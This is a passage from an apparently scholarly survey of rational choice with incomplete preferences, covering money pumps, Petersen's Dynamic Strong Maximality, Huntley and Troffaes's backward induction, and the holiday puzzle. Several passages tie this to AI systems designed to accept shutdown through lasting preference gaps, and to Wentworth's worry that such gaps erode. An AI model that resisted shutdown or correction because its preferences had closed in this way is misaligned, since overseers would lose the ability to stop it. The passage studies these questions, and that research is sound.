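The second consequence matters when the later option is an improvement, as when node 2 offers A+ = (11,0) or B. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, suggested that an agent with gaps should swap what it has only for something it strictly prefers. That policy keeps it away from A− in the original tree. Here, though, the agent would refuse to give up A for B and so would never get the chance to take A+. The Caprice Rule requires the agent to go on, because going on and taking A+ is better than keeping A at every weight. The agent may then take A+ or B. If it treated its later choice as chance, it would have to go on only if its credence in taking A+ was above about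 77%.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a more general rule, based on a principle called Strong Maximality from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). (Richard Bradley is not Steele's co-author.) Like maximality, Strong Maximality first eliminates any option to which the agent prefers another. It then eliminates any option that the agent finds exactly as good as an eliminated one. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, is indifferent between coffee and cocoa, and has a gap between tea and cocoa. Maximality permits tea and cocoa, but Strong Maximality permits only tea. The two principles differ only when preferences aren't transitive, so they permit the same options for the agent in the two-node example.

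Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, permits a plan at a node when:

- (a) the plan is strongly maximal among those still available there; and
- (b) no other plan that passes (a) was more choiceworthy earlier.

At node 2, A− and B both pass (a), so condition (b) has to exclude A−. A is no longer available, so it can't be the "other plan", and the agent never preferred B to A−. "More choiceworthy" must therefore mean that B was acceptable in the whole tree when A− was not. Petersen's theorems depend on this reading, since otherwise the agent could still end up with A−. Because (b) selects only among plans that pass (a), an agent following the rule never chooses against a preference it has at the time.

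### What Petersen proves

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also avoids sure losses and takes sure gains whenever its preferences permit. In the two-node example, an agent that applies maximality one node at a time is unexploitable but not opportunistic, because it can end up with A−, though its preferences never force it to.

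His main result for a known tree without chance nodes is that Dynamic Strong Maximality permits a plan's continuation at a later node exactly when it permitted the plan at the start. The agent can therefore reach every strongly maximal outcome of the whole tree and no others. It can also reconsider at each node and switch to another permitted plan without ever following a dominated plan.

The proofs rest on several assumptions:

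- The agent's preferences contain no cycle in which each option is at least as preferred as the next and at least one is strictly preferred. (This condition, Suzumura consistency, is weaker than transitivity. Bradley shows that Strong Maximality always leaves at least one permitted option exactly when preferences satisfy it.)
- The agent's preferences between plans stay the same as it moves through the tree.
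- Where there are chance nodes, the agent has a precise probability for each event and values a plan by averaging its possible continuations.
- If the agent simply picks afresh at each node, the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

The last assumption fails if, for instance, someone predicts the agent's later choice and uses that prediction to decide what to offer. Petersen shows that the agent can avoid this assumption by using backward induction and applying his rule at each node.

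He combines this with a procedure from Rabinowicz called splitting. When several options are permitted at a later node, the agent creates a version of the problem for each option, assuming that it will take that option. It then solves every version and compares the solutions. In the two-node example, the agent should stop in the version where it would later take A−, and may stop or go on in the version where it would later take B, so splitting gives the right list.

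Splitting isn't enough for every agent that Petersen considers. Suppose the person with the drinks can either have tea now or go on to choose between coffee and cocoa. In the version where she takes cocoa, she compares it only with tea and finds both acceptable. The comparison leaves out coffee, which would have counted against cocoa. Condition (b) refers to the whole tree, so it includes coffee again.

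Comparing whole plans also gives clear answers in two of Gustafsson's trees where the precautionary rule did badly. In the Precaution Money Pump, the agent rejects the plans that end in A−, A−− or B−, which leaves two. It can refuse two offers and accept B, or refuse three and keep A. Both plans turn down the first offer, which the precautionary rule required the agent to accept. In the Dual-Souring Money Pump, where the precautionary rule gave no guidance, comparing plans allows the agent to go up and take B or go down and take A.

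Petersen, who claims that agents with gaps are unexploitable, thus disagrees with Gustafsson about what rationality requires at each node, not about any calculation. Gustafsson's trap works only on an agent that must guard against B− at node 4, and Petersen's agent plans not to take B−.

### Finding the permitted plans in a large tree

Listing every plan soon becomes impractical. If each path through a tree has at least n choice nodes, with at least two options at each, there are at least 2ⁿ plans, so ten choices in a row give more than a thousand. Kikuti and colleagues devised a form of backward induction that passes sets of plans up the tree instead of single values. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, extended it so that the agent applies its decision rule at chance nodes as well as at choice nodes. It goes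 as follows:

1. At each of the last nodes, list the available plans and discard those the rule rejects.
2. Move back one node and combine the surviving plans from its branches into longer ones.
3. Apply the rule to these and discard any it rejects.
4. Repeat until the first node.

Their example is a walker in the Lake District who is deciding whether to take a waterproof. She can also first buy a newspaper, at a cost of c, to read the weather forecast. Before subtracting that cost, the results are:

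| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Waterproof | 10 | 15 |
| No waterproof | 5 | 20 |

Her best estimate is that the newspaper has a 60% chance of forecasting rain, and that the chance of rain is 70% if it does and 20% if it forecasts dry weather. She doesn't fully trust these figures, so she gives them a weight of 90% and gives the other 10% to a probability distribution she knows nothing about. She prefers one plan to another only if its expected value is higher whatever that distribution is. She has six possible plans, two without the newspaper and four with it.

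Without the newspaper, taking the waterproof gains her 5 if it rains and loses her 5 if it doesn't. On her best estimate these cancel out, and the unknown distribution could favor either plan, so neither is ruled out. After a forecast of rain, taking the waterproof is better by at least 0.9. After a dry forecast, leaving it behind is better by at least 1.2. Following the forecast is therefore the only newspaper plan that isn't ruled out.

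At the first node, she compares three plans instead of six. She should buy the newspaper if it costs less than 0.58. If it costs more than 1.58, she shouldn't buy it, and may either take the waterproof or leave it. Between these prices, she may choose any of the three plans. If she had trusted her estimates completely, the cutoff for buying would have been a single price, 1.2.

### When the shortcut gives the right answer

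Discarding plans early is safe only if the agent would also have rejected them when comparing all the plans at once. Huntley and Troffaes prove that a decision rule guarantees this in every tree exactly when it meets four conditions. In words, and leaving out a technical qualification to the first, they are:

- If two options have the same results in every case that is still possible, the rule permits both or neither.
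- Removing rejected options from a set doesn't change which of the others the rule permits.
- An option rejected from a set stays rejected when the set grows.
- If the rule rejects an option once some event has occurred, it also rejects a plan to take that option if the event occurs, provided that the agent can vary this part of the plan while keeping the rest fixed.

Together, the second and third conditions let the agent divide its options into groups, choose from each group, and then choose among the options chosen. Neither condition requires a permitted option to stay permitted when the set grows, so the method can keep A− at node 2 and drop it at node 1, where A is also being compared.

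| Decision rule | When it permits an option | Safe to use at each node? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | The agent prefers no other option to it | Yes |
| E-admissibility | It is best on at least one accepted weight or probability distribution | Yes |
| Interval dominance | Its highest expected value is at least as high as every other option's lowest | No |
| Γ-maximin | Its lowest expected value is at least as high as every other option's lowest | No |

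Levi's E-admissibility can be stricter than maximality. If the agent could also choose C = (4.5, 4.5), C would score 4.5 at every weight. A scores 4 at a weight of 0.4, and B scores 4 at 0.6. Neither is better than C at every weight, so maximality permits C. But at every weight at least one of A and B scores 5 or more, so C is never best and E-admissibility rejects it.

Interval dominance fails the fourth condition. In Huntley and Troffaes's counterexample, one option is worth exactly 1 and another has an expected value between 2 and 3, so the rule rejects the first. Suppose the agent chooses between them only if an event with a probability of one half occurs, and otherwise receives a gamble worth between 1 and 3. A plan with the first option is then worth between 1 and 2, and a plan with the second is worth between 1.5 and 3. These ranges overlap, so the rule permits both plans, although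 backward induction would already have discarded the plan with the first option. Interval dominance is still useful as a first filter because it takes little computation and never discards a plan that maximality would permit. The agent can then apply maximality to the remaining plans.

Γ-maximin can fail more seriously, because backward induction may select a plan that is worse than another available one. The two methods can also select different plans. For example, backward induction led Siniscalchi's agent with the amber, blue and green balls away from the plan it valued most at the start.

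Even with a suitable rule, the method saves work only where the agent has preferences. An agent might face ten choices in a row, each offering a unit of the first good, a unit of the second, or a slightly soured version of either. There are about a million plans. Backward induction removes every plan with a soured unit, which leaves 1,024. It can't remove any more, because the agent has a gap between any two different totals.

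### Why more is permitted later than any plan allows

In their paper on subtree perfectness, Huntley and Troffaes consider someone who can take scones or go on to choose between cake and ice cream. If he looks at the whole decision tree and decides to go on and have ice cream, he should also choose ice cream when offered only cake or ice cream. A method is subtree perfect if its solution at each later node is the same whether one considers that node alone or as part of the larger tree.

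Comparing whole plans doesn't meet this standard in the two-node example. The only permitted plan that reaches node 2 takes B there, but an agent considering node 2 alone may take either A− or B. More generally, Huntley and Troffaes prove that any method that chooses plans by applying a decision rule to their results can be subtree perfect in every tree only if the rule ranks all options completely and transitively. An agent that respects the gaps in its preferences will therefore fail to meet the standard in at least one tree.

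They were surprised to find that backward induction needs less than this. Under maximality, a plan approved at the start never includes a later choice that the rule would forbid if that node were considered on its own. The agent can therefore carry out "go on and take B" without choosing against a preference at either node. But the converse fails, as the case of A− shows, because the rule can permit a choice at the later node that no plan approved at the start includes.

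The philosopher Edward McClennen divides subtree perfectness into two requirements. Dynamic consistency requires that the plans an agent accepts later are exactly the continuations of those it accepted at the start. Separability requires that only what the agent can still reach matters to its choice. Applying maximality afresh at each node satisfies separability but gives up dynamic consistency. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, does the reverse. For example, suppose two agents with the same preferences are both choosing between A− and B, but one turned down A to get there and the other never had the chance of A. The rule forbids A− to the first agent and permits it to the second.

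Huntley and Troffaes think subtree perfectness is desirable and that one should think carefully before abandoning it. They add that its absence might not matter when the agent instructs other people in advance and can't change its mind.

### Choices the agent did not foresee

Wentworth objects that the Caprice Rule works only if the agent knows in advance which trades will be available. He thinks small decision trees are a poor model of most real situations. Thornley replies that the agent can represent its uncertainty as a chance node in the tree.

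Suppose that if the agent goes on, it has an even chance of being able to choose between A+ and B, and otherwise gets B. The plan of going on and taking A+ if possible then scores 5.2 at a weight of 0.4 and 5.3 at a weight of 0.6, while stopping with A scores 4 and 6. Each option scores higher at one of the weights, so the agent has a gap between them and may stop. The rule required the agent to go on when A+ was certain to be available. With these numbers, it requires this only when the chance of being able to take A+ is above about 77%.

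One might object that stopping is still a mistake here, since going on brings something better than A if A+ is available and something no worse than A if it isn't. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) calls a strategy dominated when another does at least as well whatever happens and better in some event. For an agent with gaps, "at least as well" is more demanding than "no worse", because B is no worse than A but isn't at least as good either. Thornley shows that the weaker test would lead to circular preferences. Let B+ be (0,11) and B− be (0,9), and suppose that the agent preferred any option that was never worse and sometimes better:

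- It would prefer B to a coin toss that gives B− on heads and A+ on tails, since B is better than B− and no worse than A+.
- It would prefer that coin toss to A.
- It would prefer A to a coin toss that gives A− on heads and B+ on tails.
- It would prefer this second coin toss to B.

The agent would therefore cycle from B back to B. Thornley compares plans by preferences between whole lotteries, which avoids the cycle, but the agent may then pass up a good chance of A+.

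Chance nodes can't represent an offer that the agent has never thought of, so Petersen extends his rule to cover such cases. Suppose the agent believes that going on leads to B, goes on, and then discovers that it can take A− instead. Under the extended rule, the agent adds the new options to the old tree and doesn't take something if it knows it could have had something better. So it keeps B, even though its original plan didn't mention this choice.

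If the surprise is an improvement, the agent may already have lost the chance to get it. No rule could have helped an agent that stopped with A because it didn't know about A+. Petersen blames this mistake on the agent's ignorance rather than on gaps in its preferences, because an agent that was indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake.

### Whether a plan fills the gaps

An agent that has turned down A will now always take B rather than A−, just as it would if it preferred B. This illustrates a more general worry, which Petersen calls the trammelling concern, that an agent with gaps that follows his rule will, after enough choices, behave like an agent with complete preferences. (He says in the discussion of *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem* that he made up the term "trammelling".) This matters in practice because some designs for AI systems that accept shutdown rely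 on gaps that last.

Petersen first answers that a known tree involves no trammelling. He distinguishes the options that an agent's preferences permit, those they make mandatory, and the one it actually takes. His example is a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once it starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone either way. Similarly, an agent that goes on and takes B hasn't lost an option along the way, because A− was unacceptable from the start and both A and B were permitted.

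Commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that this defines the problem away. As he understands the rule, the agent somehow picks one of the permitted plans at the beginning and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. It may be impossible to know in advance which preferences these will be, but he doesn't see why that matters. He says the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling". For the uses he has in mind, the agent's behavior matters, not how many plans it could have adopted.

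Wentworth is right that an observer could explain the outcome of any single run through a known tree without chance nodes as if the agent's preferences had no gaps. The agent ends up with some outcome to which it prefers no other available one, and there is always a completion that puts this outcome first, where a completion is a ranking without gaps that agrees with all the agent's preferences. If the agent stops with A, it acts like an agent with a weight of 0.55, and if it takes B, like one with a weight of 0.45. Wentworth's description of the agent as locked into its first plan is too strong, because Petersen's agent may switch between permitted plans, but the observer's explanation would still work if it switched.

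Petersen replies that a few choices never fully reveal an agent's preferences, and that the test is whether a complete ranking would predict what it does next. One of his examples has the agent choose between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keep both results. If the amounts simply add up, the totals are:

| Choices | Total | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
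| A, then A+ | (21,0) | 8.4 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| A, then B | (10,10) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B+, then A+ | (11,11) | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| B+, then B | (0,21) | 12.6 | 10.5 | 8.4 |

The agent prefers (11,11) to (10,10), which rules out taking A and then B but permits the other three plans. After taking A, it has to take A+, but after taking B+, it may take either. If it faced the same pair of choices twice, it might end up with 21 units of the first good one time and 21 units of the second the other time. No single weight on the first good would predict both outcomes, because (21,0) is best only at weights of at least 11/21 and (0,21) only at weights of at most 10/21.

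However, this evidence of a gap depends on the agent treating the occasions separately. If it foresees both and cares about the combined result, then a total of 21 units of each good is worse at every weight than taking (11,11) twice, which gives 22 of each. Comparing whole plans would then rule out the pattern of choices that distinguished the agent from one with a fixed weight. Wentworth's charge is therefore stronger when an agent plans far ahead and adds up its results than when its choices concern unrelated matters or come up unexpectedly.

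Petersen accepts that trammelling can happen when the agent discovers new options, as when it keeps B after the unexpected offer of A−, but he proves limits on it. If the tree grows but contains no new outcomes, the agent's choice among the outcomes it originally found acceptable stays open. If new outcomes appear, the choice stays open between at least as many outcomes as there are comparability classes. The agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class, but no two from different classes.

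This second result doesn't cover the agent in the two-node example, because its outcomes don't divide into such groups. The agent prefers both A and B to (6,0), which would put all three in one group, yet it has a gap between A and B. Petersen's bound suits an agent that never compares outcomes of different kinds, however good or bad they are. He notes that his argument about known trees is conceptual, not a formal proof, and that he hasn't worked out what happens when an agent discovers new options in a tree with chance nodes.

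Wentworth later put his question in terms of behaviour, asking whether an agent that follows the rule would consistently refuse to pay to move across a gap in either direction. Petersen's theorems don't settle this. They show that the rule permits several outcomes, but an agent that always took B would satisfy the rule just as well as one whose choices varied.

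## Whether the agent has a reason to keep to its plan

A plan to take B helps the agent at node 1 only if it can expect to carry the plan out. By node 2, A is no longer available and the agent has no preference between A− and B, just as if it had never made the plan. It might still expect to take B because it has a habit of doing what it planned. Or keeping to the plan might be rational, in which case the agent could predict B just by assuming that it will choose rationally.

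Resolute choice means following an adopted plan even where one would not have chosen that way without it. In most cases it is hard to defend. If Odysseus had planned to listen to the sirens untied and stay on board, he would have had to stay while preferring to jump. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because an agent's preferences should already cover everything it cares about. A defender might say that keeping the plan brings a better result than never having adopted it. Gustafsson answers that this comparison no longer matters once the agent wants to deviate, because the agent now has an option it prefers to keeping the plan.

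This objection doesn't apply at a gap, because an agent that takes B as planned gives up nothing it prefers to B. But taking A− wouldn't go against its preferences either, so the agent still needs some reason to take one rather than the other.

### The holiday puzzle

The philosopher Brian Hedden devised a puzzle that isolates the question. This is the version in *Pick the sugar*, by Seamus Bradley (of Bradley and Steele). Someone can't rank a scuba-diving holiday against a safari, even with $50 of spending money added to either one. On Monday she has two boxes, one with safari tickets and one with scuba tickets, and she puts $50 in one of them. On Tuesday she takes one box. She knows all this from the start and will remember what she did.

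Suppose she puts the $50 in the safari box. On Tuesday she can have the safari with the $50 or the scuba holiday without it. She prefers neither to the other, so maximality permits her to take the scuba box. But she could have had both the scuba holiday and the $50 by putting the money in the scuba box. If she had chosen from all four combinations at once, maximality would have permitted only the two with the money.

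The puzzle has the same structure as the Dual-Souring Money Pump, so neither of Monday's choices is safe. The person can avoid waste only by taking the right box on Tuesday.

On Monday she prefers the plan of taking the box with the money to the plan of taking the other one. On Tuesday she has no preference between the boxes, although her tastes haven't changed. Bradley explains this by looking at the completions of her preferences, which we can again picture as members of a committee. On Monday they all agree that she shouldn't end up with the scuba holiday and no money, because they would all rather have the scuba holiday with the money. Once the money is in the safari box, she can no longer get both the scuba holiday and the money. The committee then disagrees, because a member who cares far more about scuba diving than about $50 wants the scuba box as the best remaining option, while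 the other members want the safari box.

Bradley sets out three claims that seem plausible but can't all be true:

| Claim | Who gives it up |
|---|---|
| Preferences can have gaps. | Adam Elga and Martin Peterson |
| If the agent prefers no available option to a given one, it may take that one. | Bradley |
| Taking the box without the money on Tuesday is not permitted. | Hedden, Ryan Doody and, on one interpretation, Seidenfeld |

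Some of these philosophers were writing about similar puzzles, and Bradley applies their views to this one. Gustafsson can be grouped with Elga and Peterson because he concludes that gaps are irrational.

Bradley rejects only half of maximality. He still holds that an agent may not take an option if it prefers another available one, and that it may take any option it ranks at least as high as every other. When an option is merely unbeaten, he thinks the agent's preferences don't determine whether it may take that option. Something other than those preferences can then count in favour of the box with the money.

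### Elga's objection

Two people have the same preferences on Tuesday, and each must choose between the safari with $50 and the scuba holiday without it. One put the money in the safari box on Monday and planned to take that box. The other was simply offered the same two boxes. If the plan matters, only the second person may rationally take the scuba box. Elga objects that both face the same decision, and that what is rational for them should differ only if their current preferences differ.

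His objection relies on separability, since the two people differ only in what they could have had earlier. Hedden supports separability with the more general view that every requirement of rationality concerns a person's state of mind at a single time. On this view, an old plan can matter only through its effect on her present state of mind.

Bradley rejects the reply that the two people have different options. On that reply, the first person's scuba box is really "scuba after putting the money elsewhere", which she might reasonably like less. Bradley objects that the two descriptions differ only about the past. He follows John Broome's principle that we should treat outcomes as different only if the difference could justify a preference between them, and if separability is true, a difference in the past couldn't. But anyone who thinks a plan gives the agent a reason to keep to it denies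 separability, so Bradley's answer shows only that redescribing the options doesn't avoid the conflict with separability.

### Plans that bind and plans that change preferences

On the simplest account, the plan makes it irrational for the person to take the scuba box on Tuesday, even though her preferences then are just what they would have been without a plan. On Monday she can therefore predict that she will take the safari box, provided she trusts herself to be rational. This account requires rejecting separability entirely, so Elga's objection applies to it in full.

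Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, whom Bradley quotes, object that choosing against one's preferences to carry out a plan seems to "defy the very notion of preference". They argue that if a person cares about honouring her commitments, her preferences should already reflect it. Where her preferences have a gap, she wouldn't be choosing against them, so the first part of this objection doesn't apply. But counting her integrity among her preferences may not help her, because a small improvement to one option doesn't close a gap. In the two-node example, suppose that keeping to the plan adds the same amount to B's score at every weight. At a weight of 0.6, B scores 4 and A− scores 5.4, so the agent will prefer B only if keeping to the plan adds more than 1.4, over a third of B's original score. Likewise, if $50 isn't enough to settle Tuesday's choice, a mild liking for consistency probably isn't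 either.

A very strong preference for consistency would lead the agent to keep to its plan. Gustafsson thinks that such a preference would be irrational, since the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply and merely having adopted it is no reason to keep to it.

A plan could also make the agent unable to do anything else, and the agent could then predict its choice with certainty. Gustafsson replies that people who have made a plan are normally still able to break it. If an agent can make itself unable to break its plan, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to the mast, the decision tree should include this as an extra option. The original tree doesn't have that option. Even if someone adds it, they can make it bad enough that the agent prefers not to use it.

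Alternatively, the plan might change the person's preferences, so that by Tuesday she would prefer the safari with $50 to the scuba holiday. On Monday she could predict this and use ordinary backward induction. Gustafsson makes the same point about an extra option, and adds that if agents have to replace their preferences to escape exploitation, the original preferences still seem irrational. He concludes that escaping money pumps in this way supports money-pump arguments.

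That is less damaging to gaps than to circular preferences. The person with the boxes can avoid waste without changing her preferences, since she can take the safari box without preferring it. But if she does change them, she closes the gap. An agent that closed a gap with every plan might eventually have few left, which is close to what Wentworth suspected would happen to agents that follow Petersen's rule.

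Martin Peterson (not Sami Petersen) points out that a person may have no plan. She might put $50 in the safari box without knowing that she will later choose between the boxes, and he thinks taking the other box would be just as irrational. Bradley gives this argument little weight because he finds it unclear how consistent people must be when they don't know what choices they will have later.

### Settling on one completion

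Sarah Moss offers a different explanation, developed for people with imprecise probabilities. As Bradley describes it, a person who has to act identifies with one completion of her preferences and does what is best according to it. If she identifies on Monday with a completion on which the safari is best, she puts the money in the safari box. If she still identifies with that completion on Tuesday, she takes that box. So she can predict her choice as long as she expects to keep identifying with the same completion.

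In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) has the agent choose first and change its mind afterwards. He sets aside the idea that an agent should begin by adopting a complete plan for every situation it might meet. No real agent can do this, so he thinks the advice is as useless as telling someone to hit a bullseye from twenty metres. Instead, he imagines a scoreboard that starts with every completion on it. Whenever the agent acts, the agent crosses off the completions on which that act wasn't best, and from then on it considers only those that remain.

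In the two-node example, going on is best only at weights up to 0.5, where B scores at least as high as A. An agent that goes on therefore rules out every higher weight. A− beats B only at weights above 10/19, all of which the agent has ruled out, so it takes B. If it knows that it rules out weights in this way, it can predict at node 1 that it will take B if it goes on. The person with the boxes can similarly predict that she will take whichever box she puts the money in.

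Williams gives two interpretations of the scoreboard. On the first, it is only bookkeeping, and the agent remains as undecided as before but acts as if it had made up its mind. On the second, which he finds attractive but controversial, the agent really has made up its mind, although it knows its choice was arbitrary.

Elga objects to views like the second one because the agent's state of mind changes without new evidence. Williams replies that the agent does have evidence, because it knows what it did. If it assumes that it acts rationally, it can dismiss any completion on which that act was a mistake. This reply needs a strong assumption, because an agent that thinks it was permitted either to go on or to stop learns nothing about its own weights from having gone on.

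Elga also devised a case in which the agent's predictions about itself cause trouble. A selfish man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, and it will be indeterminate whether the person who comes out is Alpha. He can spend money now on an investment that will benefit that person, or he can refuse and enjoy the money himself. He can also take a small payment worth 1 and make the same choice five minutes later. Waiting looks like a free gain. But suppose he expects to choose at random when the time comes, with even odds:

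| Option | If the person is Alpha | If the person is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse now | 10 | −90 |
| Wait, expecting even odds | 56 | −94 |
| Wait, expecting the best later choice in that column | 101 | −89 |

With even odds, waiting is worse than investing now in the first column and worse than refusing now in the second, so it is best on neither completion. Williams finds it unacceptable for Alpha to turn down the payment. The view that choosing makes up one's mind avoids this result. The completion on which Alpha survives includes certainty that he will later invest, because investing is then the rational choice. The other completion includes certainty that he will refuse, so waiting is now best on both.

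The drawback is that Alpha's prediction is odd. He knows that he has an even chance of investing, but no completion gives this a probability of one half. He has two conflicting forecasts, one on which he will certainly invest and one on which he certainly won't. He can still conclude that he should wait, because waiting is best on both.

Accounts like Moss's and Williams's can respect separability, because the two people in Elga's objection would differ in their present states of mind. Someone who had never touched the boxes but was in the same state of mind on Tuesday would choose in the same way. Bradley objects to these accounts on other grounds. He finds it implausible that putting $50 in a box changes what a person thinks of safaris. He also wants to allow for compromises that are nearly best on every completion but best on none, such as C = (4.5, 4.5) in the previous section. An agent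 that always acts on a single completion could never choose such a compromise.

Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* keeps all the completions and doesn't require the agent to choose one. If an act is permissible on some completions but not on all, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. So the two choices in the holiday puzzle can be wrong together without either being definitely wrong. If the person puts the money in the safari box on Monday and takes the scuba box on Tuesday, at least one of her choices is a mistake on every completion (leaving ties aside), but on some it is Monday's choice and on others Tuesday's. This may be a fair description of what went wrong, but it doesn't help her on Monday, because it gives her no reason to expect to take one box rather than the other.

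### Commitments that guide picking

Ruth Chang thinks that when the reasons a person already has fail to settle a choice, she can create a new one by willing something to be a reason, and then act on it. Unlike an ordinary preference for consistency, a willed reason doesn't have to outweigh anything, because it applies only when the other reasons leave the choice unsettled. So it might settle Tuesday's choice even though $50 couldn't. But the person could will a reason for the safari on Monday and one for the scuba holiday on Tuesday, so she can predict her choice only if she also knows how she will use this power.

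Bradley draws on Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's distinction between choosing and picking. A shopper faced with identical cans of soup has no reason to choose one over another, so she picks one. Philosophers usually think that all ways of picking are equally rational. Bradley agrees when the options are tied, but he thinks that some ways of picking are more rational than others when the agent's preferences have a gap.

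On his view, putting the money in the safari box commits a person to picking consistently later, even if she makes no plan and doesn't think about Tuesday. He compares this to assertion, which commits a speaker to the logical consequences of what she says, whether or not she has noticed them. The commitment can therefore cover a choice she didn't foresee, and it doesn't change her preferences.

Bradley says that she may as well let her commitment decide on Tuesday, since she has to pick one of the boxes somehow. Exercising regularly is a good policy even though there may be no strong reason to exercise on any particular Tuesday. Honouring commitments is similarly a good policy, because it ensures that she never gets something she likes less than what she could have had, as long as her preferences don't change. Exercise takes effort, whereas she has no reason to act against her commitment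 at a gap in her preferences.

A person who knows that she picks in this way can predict on Monday that she will take the box with the money. How confident she can be depends on how firm the commitment is, which Bradley leaves open. He allows that commitments might weaken over time, that a change of heart might override them, and that people might sometimes break them without fault. Even a commitment that an agent often breaks can be enough for planning. In the two-node example, an agent that treats its later choice as a chance event may go on whenever its credence in taking B is above 1/6.

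### Whether the reason for the plan survives

Gustafsson discusses the Conservative Approach, a rule that seems to suit agents with gaps in their preferences. Under this rule, an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This doesn't help agents with circular preferences, who will prefer to deviate at some point. But if rationality required agents to follow the rule, his argument that gaps are irrational would fail, because an agent in the Precaution Money Pump could plan to keep A and rely on itself to refuse B− at the last node.

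He objects that by then the agent has no reason to refuse B−. When it made the plan, it didn't prefer A to B−. It presumably rejected the plan that led to B− only because another plan led to B, which it preferred to B−. At the last node, B is no longer available, so this reason no longer applies.

The same argument works in the other examples. At node 1, the agent's only objection to going on and taking A− was that it could have A instead, but at node 2 it can no longer get A. On Monday, the person's only objection to getting the scuba holiday without the $50 was that she could have both, which is impossible once the money is in the other box.

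Bradley could reply that this shows only that the agent has no reason to *choose* as planned. He accepts that choosing should depend on present preferences and respect separability, and he applies his commitments only to picking. But this doesn't fully answer Elga, because the two people with the same boxes and the same preferences still get different assessments, now about how they should pick.

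How serious the conflict with separability is depends on what the commitment does. If it makes taking the safari box obligatory, then the person's history affects what she is rationally required to do, which is what Elga objected to. If it only gives the safari box a weaker kind of support, the conflict is milder, but then taking the scuba box may not be irrational after all. Bradley says that he isn't committed to calling it irrational, yet that was one of his three claims, and he looked for a new theory in order to preserve that claim.

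His comparison with exercise has a similar weakness. Someone who skips exercise today loses a little of the benefit. The person who takes the scuba box on Tuesday gives up nothing she prefers, because the $50 went to the safari on Monday and she doesn't prefer the safari to scuba diving even with the money. The policy benefits her mainly by letting her rely on her later choice when she decides where to put the money. That is a good reason to be someone who keeps to her plans, but Gustafsson would deny that it is also a reason to take the safari box on Tuesday.

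### Accepting the worse result

Hedden avoids the trilemma by denying that it is irrational to take the other box. Yan, in *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, reaches a similar conclusion from a conflict between three principles. Leaving out cases that involve risk, they are roughly:

- **Sequences:** It is less rational to make a series of choices that one knows will bring a worse result than another available series than to make one that won't.
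- **Parts:** If one series of choices is more rational than another, the difference must lie in how rational the individual choices are.
- **Available options:** One option is more rational than another only if it compares better on the values that matter, and options that are no longer available don't count.

To show the conflict, Yan describes two ways an agent could arrive at a choice between A and B. In the first, the agent turned down A+ for B and may now swap B for A. In the second, it turned down B+ for A and may now swap A for B. In each case, swapping leaves the agent with something worse than the option it turned down, so by the first principle the series of choices with the swap is less rational than the series without it. Both series begin with the same choice, so by the second principle the difference in rationality must lie in the later choice. Keeping B must then be more rational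 than swapping in the first case, and keeping A must be more rational in the second. By the third principle, B would have to be ahead of A and A ahead of B, which is impossible.

Yan defends the third principle, a form of separability, by arguing that an option the agent turned down earlier is a sunk cost. In an example from David Ramsay Steele, Hillary has paid for half a canal. If she wouldn't think it worthwhile to finish an identical half-canal made by nature, the money she has spent is no reason to finish this one.

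Counting what she had spent would lead Hillary to choose something worse, whereas at a gap neither option is worse. Yan accepts this difference and allows an agent at a gap to use its past options to choose between its current ones, just as Hillary might finish the canal because of what she had spent if finishing and abandoning it were equally good. But Hillary would also be free to ignore what she had spent, and the agent is free to ignore its past options. A rule that *required* the agent to consider options it no longer has would make one available option more rational than the other when neither is better.

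We could instead give up the second principle and say that a series of choices can be irrational even if no choice in it is. An agent about to complete such a series would want to know what to do, all things considered. Yan argues that there may be no answer, which would leave rationality with two conflicting assessments and no way to settle between them. If the assessment of the single choice always prevails, the assessment of the series makes no practical difference. If the assessment of the series can prevail, then past options affect what is rational now, and we have given up the third principle as well.

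So Yan rejects the first principle, using an example of two parents who have exactly the same preferences for their child. The first parent chooses A or B. The second then either keeps that choice or swaps it for a slightly worse version of the option the first turned down. If the first chooses B and the second swaps, the child gets A−, even though the parents could together have given the child A by choosing A and keeping it. But neither parent could have brought about a result they preferred by changing only their own choice. Yan concludes that neither parent is irrational, and that one person who makes both choices at different times is no less rational.

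Yan supports this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Most theorists accept that two rational players will betray each other and end up worse off. But each player would have to give something up to cooperate, whereas the second parent gives up nothing she prefers by not swapping. If she knows what her partner chose, she also knows that a swap will leave their child with less than they could have provided. Some people will think she was careless to swap. Those who think an agent has a reason to keep to its plan can add that a single person can form an intention on Monday and remember it on Tuesday, but parents who never consult each other have no shared intention to keep.

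Yan stipulates that the agent can't will itself to have complete preferences or make commitments that change its later preferences. The argument therefore doesn't apply to Moss's view or the bolder of Williams's two interpretations, on which the agent's state of mind changes. It does apply to Bradley's view, because the commitments he describes don't change preferences.

Even if Yan is right, an agent may make a practice of keeping to its plans. If it has done so reliably, it can go on from node 1 with a high credence, based on its record, that it will take B. But it can't predict B merely by assuming that it will be rational at node 2, because taking A− would be no less rational.

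## Choosing at random, and its use in AI designed to accept shutdown

If an agent at node 1 can't predict B just by assuming it will be rational, it can make its later choice predictable by leaving it to a device with known odds. If it tosses a fair coin whenever it has a preference gap, it knows before going on that A− and B are equally likely. It doesn't need a record of its past choices, and its mood doesn't affect the odds.

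### Tossing the coin at node 2 or at node 1

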